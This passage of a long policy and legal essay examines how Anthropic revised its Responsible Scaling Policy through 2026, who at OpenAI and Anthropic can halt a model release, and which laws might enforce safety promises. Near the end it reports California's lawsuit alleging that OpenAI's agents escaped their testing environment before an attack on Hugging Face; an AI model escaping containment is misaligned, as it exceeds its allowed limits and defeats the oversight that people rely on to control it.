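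The duty of fidelity does not depend on the word "promise". Anthropic called its policy "a public commitment", and it was addressing people who wanted to know what the company would do if its models became dangerous. That comes close to the assurance Scanlon describes. The main difference is that a company cannot ask the whole public to release it from its promise, as a father can ask his daughter. Since it must still be possible to change a public promise, a fair procedure for revising it has to take the place of consent.

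A safety policy can still be a promise if the company may revise it, provided that the power to revise has limits. In a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. That is true if the power is unlimited, because a company that says "we will pause unless we decide not to" has stated only its current intention. But people usually understand a power of revision to be limited. A landlord who may amend the house rules can change the laundry hours, but he can't use that power to double the rent. Similarly, calling a safety policy a "living document" suggests that the tests and safeguards will improve, and few readers would take it as a warning that the duty to pause might disappear.

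### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect on February 24, 2026. The commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards was gone, and in its place Anthropic put:

- **Company plans.** Anthropic will carry these out whatever its rivals do. For example, it will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.
- **Industry recommendations.** These are stricter standards, such as protecting a model's weights against theft by powerful states. Anthropic will argue for them but does not promise to meet them alone.
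- **Public goals.** A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists projects that Anthropic intends to complete, and the company reports on its progress.
- **Risk Reports.** Every three to six months, Anthropic explains how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The reports also cover some models that only its own staff use.
- **External review.** Outsiders must review a Risk Report if it covers a model beyond the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information.

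Anthropic also promised to delay its models in a few situations that depend on what competitors do.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out in GovAI's analysis that the starting point of Anthropic's policy has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were careless. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if competitors strengthen theirs or it has a clear lead.

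Anthropic gave other reasons for the change besides the danger of leaving careless rivals to set the pace. It said that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, so it could not make a convincing public case that others should act when a model approached one. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future standards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

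Some of these reasons are newer than others. Anthropic says it recognized from the start that some later safeguards would probably be too difficult for one company, and anyone could have foreseen in 2023 that rivals might not pause. The ambiguous tests and the lack of regulation are better reasons, because Anthropic had hoped for clear results that would lead governments to act, and got neither. But Anthropic had dealt with the same ambiguity in May 2025 by applying its stronger biological safeguards as a precaution, so ambiguous tests do not obviously justify removing the pause.

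The argument about careless rivals would be a good reason to refuse to pause in an actual emergency, but it is a weaker reason to withdraw the promise beforehand. In version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, Anthropic still acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Anthropic did, however, tell people early, as a company that expects to break a promise ought to.

### Karnofsky's defense

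Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post on LessWrong. He wrote that the main goals of such policies had included building safeguards, informing laws and creating agreement about the risks, but never a voluntary pause. The 2023 proposal he helped develop let a company continue when others were rushing ahead, but only if it openly admitted that its work was no longer safe.

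Karnofsky thinks the old policy succeeded when its aim was difficult but achievable. Blocking requests for help with biological weapons required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have blocked them so reliably without the policy. But people at Anthropic generally understood that the next level would require the company to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much.

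He also worried about honesty, because staff who know that a finding would stop the company's work have a reason not to make it. The new Risk Reports carry no such penalty, so he expects them to be more candid. The problem is real, but it arises with any rule that has consequences, and a company could solve it by having somebody independent make the finding.

Karnofsky thinks a pause by one company might be right in some circumstances, but he has very little confidence that anyone can define them in advance. He expected that, in the politics of early 2026, pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals attract money and staff. In Schelling's terms, the commitment gave Anthropic no leverage, because those rivals wanted Anthropic to stop.

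This is a good argument against an absolute promise, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to remove the pause in February. Anthropic could have kept the old policy and used its exception if necessary. Karnofsky preferred not to, although he conceded that doing so would not obviously have been wrong.

### The critics' case

One LessWrong commenter reported that Anthropic employees had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the RSP would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them. The commenter had asked them about another supposed promise, not to advance the state of AI capabilities. Many of them disputed that Anthropic had made that promise, but offered the RSP as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. According to the commenter, none of them said the RSP applied only if other companies adopted something similar.

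thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises on which many people had relied for important decisions. Another LessWrong commenter mentioned decisions about careers. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such complaints, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it. He also wished that the original policy had not given so strong an impression of a unilateral commitment.

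The old policy did contain an exception, which GovAI traces through the policy's versions. In the first version, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second, it was much broader and appeared in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

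The footnote weakens the claim that Anthropic had promised to pause whatever happened, but it does not settle the matter. If the commenter's account is accurate, employees gave a firm assurance to someone who wanted one and left out the exception. Even if an employee's remark does not bind a company, Scanlon's duty of due care required Anthropic to correct a false impression it knew about, and Williams and Freund conclude that it failed to.

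Other commenters criticized the reasoning. One argued that companies are not careful or careless by nature, so a careful company that speeds up to match a careless one is no longer careful. Another thought that Anthropic's recommendations for the industry would persuade few people if it did not follow them itself. A third questioned Anthropic's account of regulation, because the European Union's code of practice already asks developers to proceed only if they have determined that a model's systemic risks are acceptable. The answer to that objection depends partly on who decides what is acceptable, and under the code the developer decides first.

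Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first, mainly because dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favorably because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and because they value the new reports, particularly those on models that the public can't use. In their view, Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last option because it is honest.

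They still see losses from the change. A pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable but defends a release will attract much less attention. Other companies might weaken their own promises without adding any reports. Anthropic could also have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

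Their three options leave out a compromise. Anthropic could have kept the pause as the default and attached strict conditions to the exception, much as OpenAI had done ten months earlier.

### Later versions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next five months:

| Version | Effective in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2 | Defines the automated-research threshold by the pace of AI progress, and states that Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases |
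| 3.2 | April 29 | Lets the trust that oversees Anthropic request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Revises the automated-research threshold again, requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions, and guarantees full reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

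The changes have both strengthened and weakened oversight of Anthropic. Version 3.2 gave outsiders more power over the company, while version 3.4 allowed it to show its full reports to fewer employees. Anthropic said it made the second change because some of the information was very sensitive and the company was growing.

The July change, which excluded steady progress from the threshold, came at an awkward time. According to the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had a week later, on July 15, were low, but it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The dates alone do not show that Anthropic reworded the threshold to avoid crossing it. Anthropic had published a reason for the change, and it soon stopped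 denying that it had reached the threshold.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced in an amended investor prospectus on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself. Zinner explains that both can be true because the earlier statement is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is going.

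The February rewrite therefore made a practical difference in less than nine months. GovAI notes that Anthropic had used the version 3.0 threshold as its working definition of the most advanced research threshold in the old policy. By Karnofsky's account, reaching that level would have required Anthropic to protect against state-backed theft. Without that protection, it would have had to pause or use the exception. Under the new policy, Anthropic must pursue its Roadmap goals and accept outside review of a heavily redacted report, but it must delay its models only if one of the competitor conditions applies. Because Anthropic has reworded the threshold twice, the old policy might have applied somewhat earlier or later.

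Anthropic last updated its policy page on December 2, 2026, but still listed version 3.4 of the policy as the most recent. The company also uses the page to announce changes to its Roadmap and its procedure for reporting breaches, so an update does not necessarily mean a new version of the policy.

### Tests for a fair revision

People need enough warning to act before a developer drops a promise. An employee might want to leave, and a legislator might want to revive a bill. Anthropic requires itself to publish a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy no later than the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give any warning. It announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, although Karnofsky had shown previews to some people and collected their comments. A better rule would let stricter terms apply at once but delay looser ones by, say, 90 days.

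A developer should explain every important change and say what it has learned since it made the promise. Anthropic explained the main change at length and keeps a public log of later ones, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. But GovAI found no explanation of why version 3.0 of the policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks or the references to cyber operations. Anthropic had been assessing cyber operations but had never made them a formal category. Still, the omission soon looked odd, because in April the company withheld Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities.

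A revision deserves more suspicion the closer the developer is to triggering the promise. In Anthropic's favor, Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, and the company says it wanted to finish before it reached the higher levels. Karnofsky also says that a high level of risk from current models did not prompt the change. But on February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, which was one of its existing thresholds. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. Little was lost in practice, because crossing the threshold required Anthropic to make a written case about the risks from misaligned models, and it was already publishing reports on sabotage. Anthropic had also relaxed a security standard in May 2025, shortly before a release. A developer can avoid this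 suspicion by applying looser terms only to models it has not begun to train.

Karnofsky rejected the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy at any time, since this revision took about a year. A delay that long would stop a company from changing its rules in the middle of a launch. But Anthropic's procedure does not guarantee such a delay, and versions 3.2 and 3.3 each came 27 days after the previous version.

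The people who would gain from loosening a promise should not be the only ones who approve the change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. One LessWrong commenter complained that few people had mentioned how much Amodei and Karnofsky stood to gain financially from the company's success. That financial interest does not make their arguments wrong, but it is a good reason to require the consent of someone who doesn't share it whenever a change weakens a safeguard.

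When a promise is replaced, it helps to ask what the old term did and whether anything new does the same. The old pause clause gave staff a reason to build safeguards, would have alerted the public to a serious danger, and could have stopped a dangerous model.

The Roadmap may do the first of these jobs. One of its goals was for Anthropic to build an internal method of finding ways around the biological weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do this. The deadline was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic finished in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic judged its own success and had chosen a goal it thought it could reach, whereas the old clause was based on how much protection a dangerous model would need.

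Risk Reports and external reviews are a partial substitute for the alarm. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's July models might have crossed the threshold, which few outsiders could have done under the old policy. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, because it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

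Neither the Roadmap nor the reports can stop a model. Only the competitor conditions replace the part of Anthropic's old promise that could.

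## Putting someone inside the company in charge of the promise

A pause clause takes effect only when somebody decides that it applies. At OpenAI the chief executive decides, and at Anthropic the chief executive and one other employee decide together. Chief executives also have to answer for lost sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus for the company's share sale, reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If holding back a new model cost Anthropic a tenth of its sales for six weeks, it would lose nearly $800 million. An employee who recommends the delay has to persuade the chief executive to accept that loss, or find somebody else with the power to order the delay.

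### A release decision at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI has built Heron, a model that outperforms the best human research scientists, and plans to release it on Friday. Its safety staff doubt that the safeguards work. They send their evidence to the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has chosen, then decides.

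The group has little protection from the executives it advises. They appoint its members for one-year terms, so a member who objects to Heron might not be reappointed. They also choose its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. OpenAI denies the group any power to "filibuster", so it can't hold up a release by refusing to finish its review. In an emergency, waiting for a committee might let the harm spread, which is a good reason to let executives act alone, but mostly to stop a model. OpenAI could allow that and still require the group's recommendation before any release.

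The next check is the Safety and Security Committee. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. The framework sets no deadline for telling the committee about a disagreement, so the committee might not hear of the doubts about Heron until after Friday.

OpenAI strengthened the committee in October 2025, when it put its commercial business under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and under a memorandum with California's attorney general it can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The foundation can also appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. On paper this is a strong check, because people who do not run the company can block the release of a specific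 model. But an order to halt Heron's release would not by itself stop OpenAI from using Heron to design its successor.

The committee is also not fully independent. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings but has no vote. These arrangements reduce the conflict of interest, but the foundation owns 26% of the business, so it bears about a quarter of any fall in the company's value.

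A board's legal power to remove a chief executive may have little effect if staff and investors resist. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety, so the episode did not test a safety veto. But a committee that halted a lucrative release would face the same staff and investors, and it would need enough of them to accept the order.

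### A release decision at Anthropic

If Anthropic owned Heron, its experts would assess the model in a Risk Report and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would then decide whether the assessment was adequate and whether to go ahead, and would tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterward. In February 2026 Anthropic required comments from "separate internal reviewers". Version 3.4 of the policy calls only for "comprehensive internal feedback", which gives less assurance that the people commenting did not help write the report.

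The board and the Trust must also approve the report if a comparison with other developers plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. Heron would probably qualify, since Anthropic could argue that a careless rival will have a similar model in three months anyway. Requiring their approval makes sense, because a company can use that argument to excuse almost any risk. But if executives call Heron's risk low in itself, their own approval is enough, so the rule gives them a reason to understate the risk. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgment calls in interpreting the policy, presumably including what counts as a major role.

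Timing weakens the check further. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between Risk Reports, it must publish an analysis of that model, but the policy does not require the board or the Trust to approve it. When the board and the Trust do vote on a Risk Report, they may not yet have heard from outside reviewers, who can receive the report a week later than they do and then need time to study it. Anthropic wants to move toward finishing external reviews before the vote.

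The prospectus did not settle who makes the final decision. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" for executives to defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model.

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a model cannot go into general release until a corporate body accepts the argument that it is safe. That body is part of Google, an ordinary company, and no outside trust or nonprofit elects Google's directors.

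### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic's Trust is supposed to have five members, who choose their own successors. They hold no equity in the company, according to Anthropic (2026), so they lose no money if a model is late. That makes them better placed to judge a delay than anyone else with formal power at Anthropic. Their powers in late 2026 were mostly indirect:

| Power | What the Trust can do with it | Limit |
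|---|---|---|
| Elect and remove four of the seven directors | Replace directors who refuse to stop a dangerous model | Slow, and the new directors must agree |
| Approve some Risk Reports | Refuse to endorse a case that depends on rivals' conduct | Applies only if executives make that case |
| Request an external review of a Risk Report (since April 2026) | Get a second opinion when the policy does not require one | The reviewer cannot stop a release, and the review may be private |
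| Approve external reviewers (since April 2026) | Reject a reviewer who is too close to the company | Anthropic selects the candidates |
| Receive regular briefings (since April 2026) | Learn about training, tests and safeguards | Anthropic decides what goes into them |

The April additions let the trustees ask for an expert, which matters because of their backgrounds. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July, and the Trust added an astrophysicist in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds may be good at noticing an executive's conflict of interest, but they need an expert to tell them whether a filter against biological weapons works.

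The Trust may have stronger powers that outsiders can't see. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can block important company decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. That power could cover a model release, but nobody can rely on it without knowing the terms.

The Trust can also lose control of the board because a seat is vacant. In early October 2026, one of its four board seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The Trust had elected three of the remaining directors, and shareholders had elected the other three, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. The chief executive broke ties, so Amodei would have won any vote that split along those lines.

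Later that month Anthropic filed its prospectus, which gave its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Anthropic created five classes of common stock and put only one on sale. Outside investors will therefore find it hard to force the company to release a model. The founders can resist this pressure, but they also own stock that may lose value if a model is late.

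Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. In the earlier company charter, loops found no way for shareholders to overrule the Trust without its consent, and guessed that the mechanism was in the unpublished trust agreement. If Mowshowitz is right, the Trust can check a chief executive who has lost his colleagues' support, but perhaps not one backed by the founders and employees.

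The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Trust elected both of them. But because the Trust controls the board, stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent committee for nominations and governance, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put a member of management, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The Trust's control was intended to make the board more independent of management, but in this respect it has allowed management a larger role.

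### What public benefit status allows

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's commercial business. The directors of such a company must balance the interests of its shareholders, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. According to the charter documents that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

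This status gives directors a defense. If Anthropic's board held Heron back for six months and shareholders complained about lost profits, the directors could reply that the law requires them to consider the people Heron might harm. Directors of ordinary companies already have considerable freedom to make unpopular decisions, so the extra protection may be modest.

The same status does not compel them to hold Heron back. They could release it and argue that its discoveries will benefit humanity, since the company's purpose includes developing AI and the law does not fix how much weight safety must have. Under Delaware's statute, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, so a member of the public whom Heron endangers cannot. Some investors may still pay less for the stock because of this status, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), which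 would mean they take the permission to hold a model back seriously.

### Staff as enforcers

Employees can see a model's test results before the public knows the model exists, so they may notice a broken promise first. At OpenAI, any employee can report a possible breach of the framework. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, although the company can withhold highly sensitive details.

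Anthropic has more detailed rules. Staff can report a breach anonymously and choose who receives the report. Their options must include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not answer to that officer. If the complaint is about that officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, who makes the same decisions as the officer. Every quarter, the board receives a summary of all reports, including those in which investigators found no breach. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated reporting procedure that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

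Non-disparagement agreements forbid people to criticize a company. Anthropic also promises not to use them to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, and to let anyone who signs one disclose that it exists. This protects a former employee who calls Heron dangerous, but it does not release them from a duty to keep test results confidential. Unless a whistleblower law protects the disclosure, the public may hear the accusation without the evidence.

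These channels can help enforce only what the clause requires. Under Anthropic's current policy, the developer of Heron would have no duty to stop, because a careless rival is close behind. An employee who correctly thought that Heron might cause a catastrophe could therefore have no violation to report.

Some employees have left instead. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. The newsletter also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded, speaking for himself, that he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit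 and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports.

A resignation is more credible than an anonymous complaint, because the person gives up a job to make the point. Robinson had also seen OpenAI's safety work up close. But "broken" is a judgment about a culture, and OpenAI's reply is just as general, so an outsider can't use either to decide whether the company released a particular model in breach of its framework. Outsiders also can't check the fears about unreleased models that Axios reported among employees on November 24, because they have no model to examine. They can treat such fears as a reason to ask questions, but not as proof of a breach.

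On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to quit in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The companies would lose skilled people and the credibility those people lend. But the companies would also lose the employees most likely to object to a bad decision, and a researcher who leaves Anthropic can no longer read its unredacted Risk Reports. This is George the chemist's problem again, and the answer depends on what the employee can achieve by staying. An employee who is unsure could ask when a staff objection last delayed a model, and if nobody can name an occasion, the case for staying is weak.

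When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, employees acting together helped bring him back within four days. A workforce that can reverse a board's decision could probably also refuse to launch a model. But employees who own shares bear part of the cost of a delay, so their interests may be closer to the chief executive's than to the public's.

### Signs that oversight has failed

Executives who bear the cost of a delay rarely need to overrule anyone openly. They can appoint agreeable advisers, send the evidence late, or describe the risk in a way that avoids a vote. Each method leaves traces that a board, or an outsider with access to the records, could look for:

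| Who is supposed to object | How the check can fail | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Members learn to recommend what the chief executive will accept | Members who opposed a release lose their places at the next round of appointments |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | It learns of a dispute too late, or its members give weight to the foundation's stake | Reports reach it after the launch, or it approves a release against expert advice without giving a reason |
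| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer accepts a claim of low risk that avoids a vote by the board and the Trust | An outside reviewer finds that the case really depended on what rivals were doing |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | It relies on incomplete briefings, or the founders and employees overrule it | The Trust learns of a serious risk from the press, or loses a power soon after a dispute |
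| Staff | They keep quiet to protect their jobs or shares | Former employees describe breaches that nobody reported at the time |

A record without conflict is weak evidence that executives would listen to an objection. Suppose that OpenAI's chief executive has followed the group's last 20 recommendations, all of them in favor of release. The models may have been safe, or the members may have given up objecting. An observer can begin to tell which by comparing the group's findings with those of evaluators whom the executives did not appoint. If those evaluators repeatedly find serious problems in models that the group approved without comment, the group is probably not independent enough.

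Outsiders can't yet make most of these comparisons. GovAI finds that even Anthropic's new reports rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose about itself. Both companies could publish a few facts about each major release without revealing anything useful to a rival or an attacker. These include the date the board's committee received the evidence, whether the safety advisers recommended delay, and whether the chief executive followed their advice.

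## Making the promise enforceable at law

Suppose Heron's developer has publicly promised not to release the model without working safeguards, and then does so anyway. The board allows it and no employee objects in time. Someone outside the company would have to go to court, but the public has no general right to sue a company for breaking its word. A plaintiff needs a specific kind of claim, and American law offers five that might fit:

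| Claim | Who can sue | What they must prove | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A party to the agreement, or someone it was meant to benefit | The company made a promise in exchange for something and broke it | Compensation, or occasionally an order to perform |
| Promissory estoppel | Someone who relied on the promise | A clear promise, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss | Usually the loss from relying on it |
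| Negligent undertaking | Someone who suffered physical harm | The company took on a protective task, did it carelessly, and so raised the risk or led people to rely on it | Damages |
| Deceptive practice | Regulators and attorneys general, and in some states private plaintiffs | A statement likely to mislead people about something important to them | Injunctions, penalties or refunds |
| Securities fraud | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | An important false statement made knowingly or recklessly; private investors must also show that it cost them money | Compensation for the fall in the share price, or penalties |

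### Contract and reliance

A public safety policy is rarely a contract, because its readers give nothing in return. The best-known exception is *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892). The company had advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball as directed, and an English court made it pay a woman who had done so. Readers had to do something specific to qualify for the money, whereas Anthropic's RSP doesn't require its readers to do anything.

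An employee might do better with promissory estoppel, which lets a court enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on, even if they gave nothing in return. Suppose a researcher turned down a job that paid $100,000 a year more because Anthropic had promised to pause. She would have to show that the promise was clear and her reliance reasonable, even though the policy had an exception for when rivals were careless and Anthropic could revise it. If she won, the court would probably award her some of the lost pay and leave the model on sale.

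A developer that wants to be bound can sign a contract with someone who has a reason to enforce it, much as Schelling's house buyer made a bet with a third party. It could agree to pay a university $500 million if it releases a model before the university's laboratory has approved the safeguards. The university would have to give something in return, such as testing the safeguards. The sum would also have to be a reasonable estimate of the harm from a breach, because American courts refuse to enforce payments meant only as punishment. Antitrust law makes a rival AI company a poor choice of partner.

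### Negligent undertaking

A person who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly, even if he had no duty to protect them in the first place. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a barge ran aground, allegedly because the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse had gone out. The US Supreme Court allowed the suit. It reasoned that the Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep it working or warn them that it was out.

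A safety framework is like the lighthouse if people have taken fewer precautions because of it. Suppose a hospital put off upgrading its network because Heron's developer had promised to withhold any model that could break into it, and attackers then used Heron to shut down the ventilators, killing several patients. The patients' families would have to show that the developer had undertaken to protect people like them, that it failed to take reasonable care (which a court might judge by something like the Hand test), and that the hospital's reliance on the promise led to the deaths.

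If nobody relied on the promise, the families would have to show that the developer's carelessness put the patients in more danger than they would have faced without the promise. That is difficult, because a broken promise to pause usually leaves people no worse off than no promise.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint against OpenAI and Altman in a San Francisco court, alleges negligent undertaking as well as defective design and failure to warn. A ruling on the negligent undertaking claim could help show whether courts will apply that doctrine to an AI company.

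A developer can usually limit this kind of liability by giving notice. The Coast Guard could have shut the lighthouse for good if it had told sailors. Similarly, Anthropic openly withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026, which makes it harder for anyone to claim that they relied on it after that date. The doctrine also requires physical harm, so it cannot stop a release in advance, and the company could not pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe.

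### Deceptive statements

The Federal Trade Commission can sue over deceptive statements before anyone is hurt, and state attorneys general have similar powers. A company cannot necessarily defeat such a suit by arguing that its safety policy was a contribution to public debate. Nike made that argument about its public statements on working conditions in its suppliers' factories, but in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) the California Supreme Court held that the statements were commercial speech, so the state's consumer laws could apply.

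Proving that a promise was false is hard, because a company that sincerely promised to pause in 2023 and changed its mind in 2026 did not lie in 2023. A plaintiff needs a false statement about the present, such as "we monitor every training run", or evidence that executives kept advertising the promise after deciding to break it. Courts usually dismiss general claims such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague.

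California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's statements about what it was already doing. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. The state still has to prove these allegations.

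Bonta also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports. A nuisance claim does not depend on any promise. If it succeeds, the court could order OpenAI to end the dangerous practice. Such an order may be the closest existing law comes to a court-ordered pause.

Other states have acted against OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General sued in June under the state's deceptive-practices law, seeking an injunction, damages and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). In August, a multistate letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) faulted the company for failing to confirm that its testing environment was actually isolated.

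Private plaintiffs have a harder time. Since 2004, they can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the conduct, and they can get an injunction or restitution but not damages. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other advocacy groups, asks for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups may be able to show a loss by pointing to the staff time they spent responding to the companies' conduct, a kind of loss the California Supreme Court accepted from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023).

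### Investors' claims

In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 miners. Investors who had bought shares while Massey was praising its safety record sued for securities fraud, and the company's new owner settled for $265 million. An AI company that boasts of its safeguards could face a similar suit if an accident showed its claims to be false and lowered its share price.

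A company that sells shares to the public faces a stricter rule for its registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can recover their losses from the company if the document contained an important false statement, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to describe its safety commitments accurately in its prospectus.

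Any money recovered under securities law would go to shareholders, not to the people a model endangers. The company could also protect itself by warning investors that it may abandon its safety commitments under competitive pressure, because the law punishes misleading investors about a pause clause, not ignoring it.

### What the new statutes require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, can make a developer's own pause clause legally binding. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews them before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company.

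SB 53 does not require a developer's framework to contain a pause clause. A developer that promises only to consider its test results before a release can comply by considering them. If it promises to withhold a model that fails the tests, releasing that model breaks the law, so a cautious lawyer may advise against making that promise.

New York and Illinois have similar laws, and the European Union has a stronger one:

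| Law | Rule on pausing | Changes to the framework | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | No duty to pause, but a developer must follow its own framework | Publish them with a justification within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same | Same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois's SB 315, framework and audits from January 2028 | Same, with an annual outside audit | Same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
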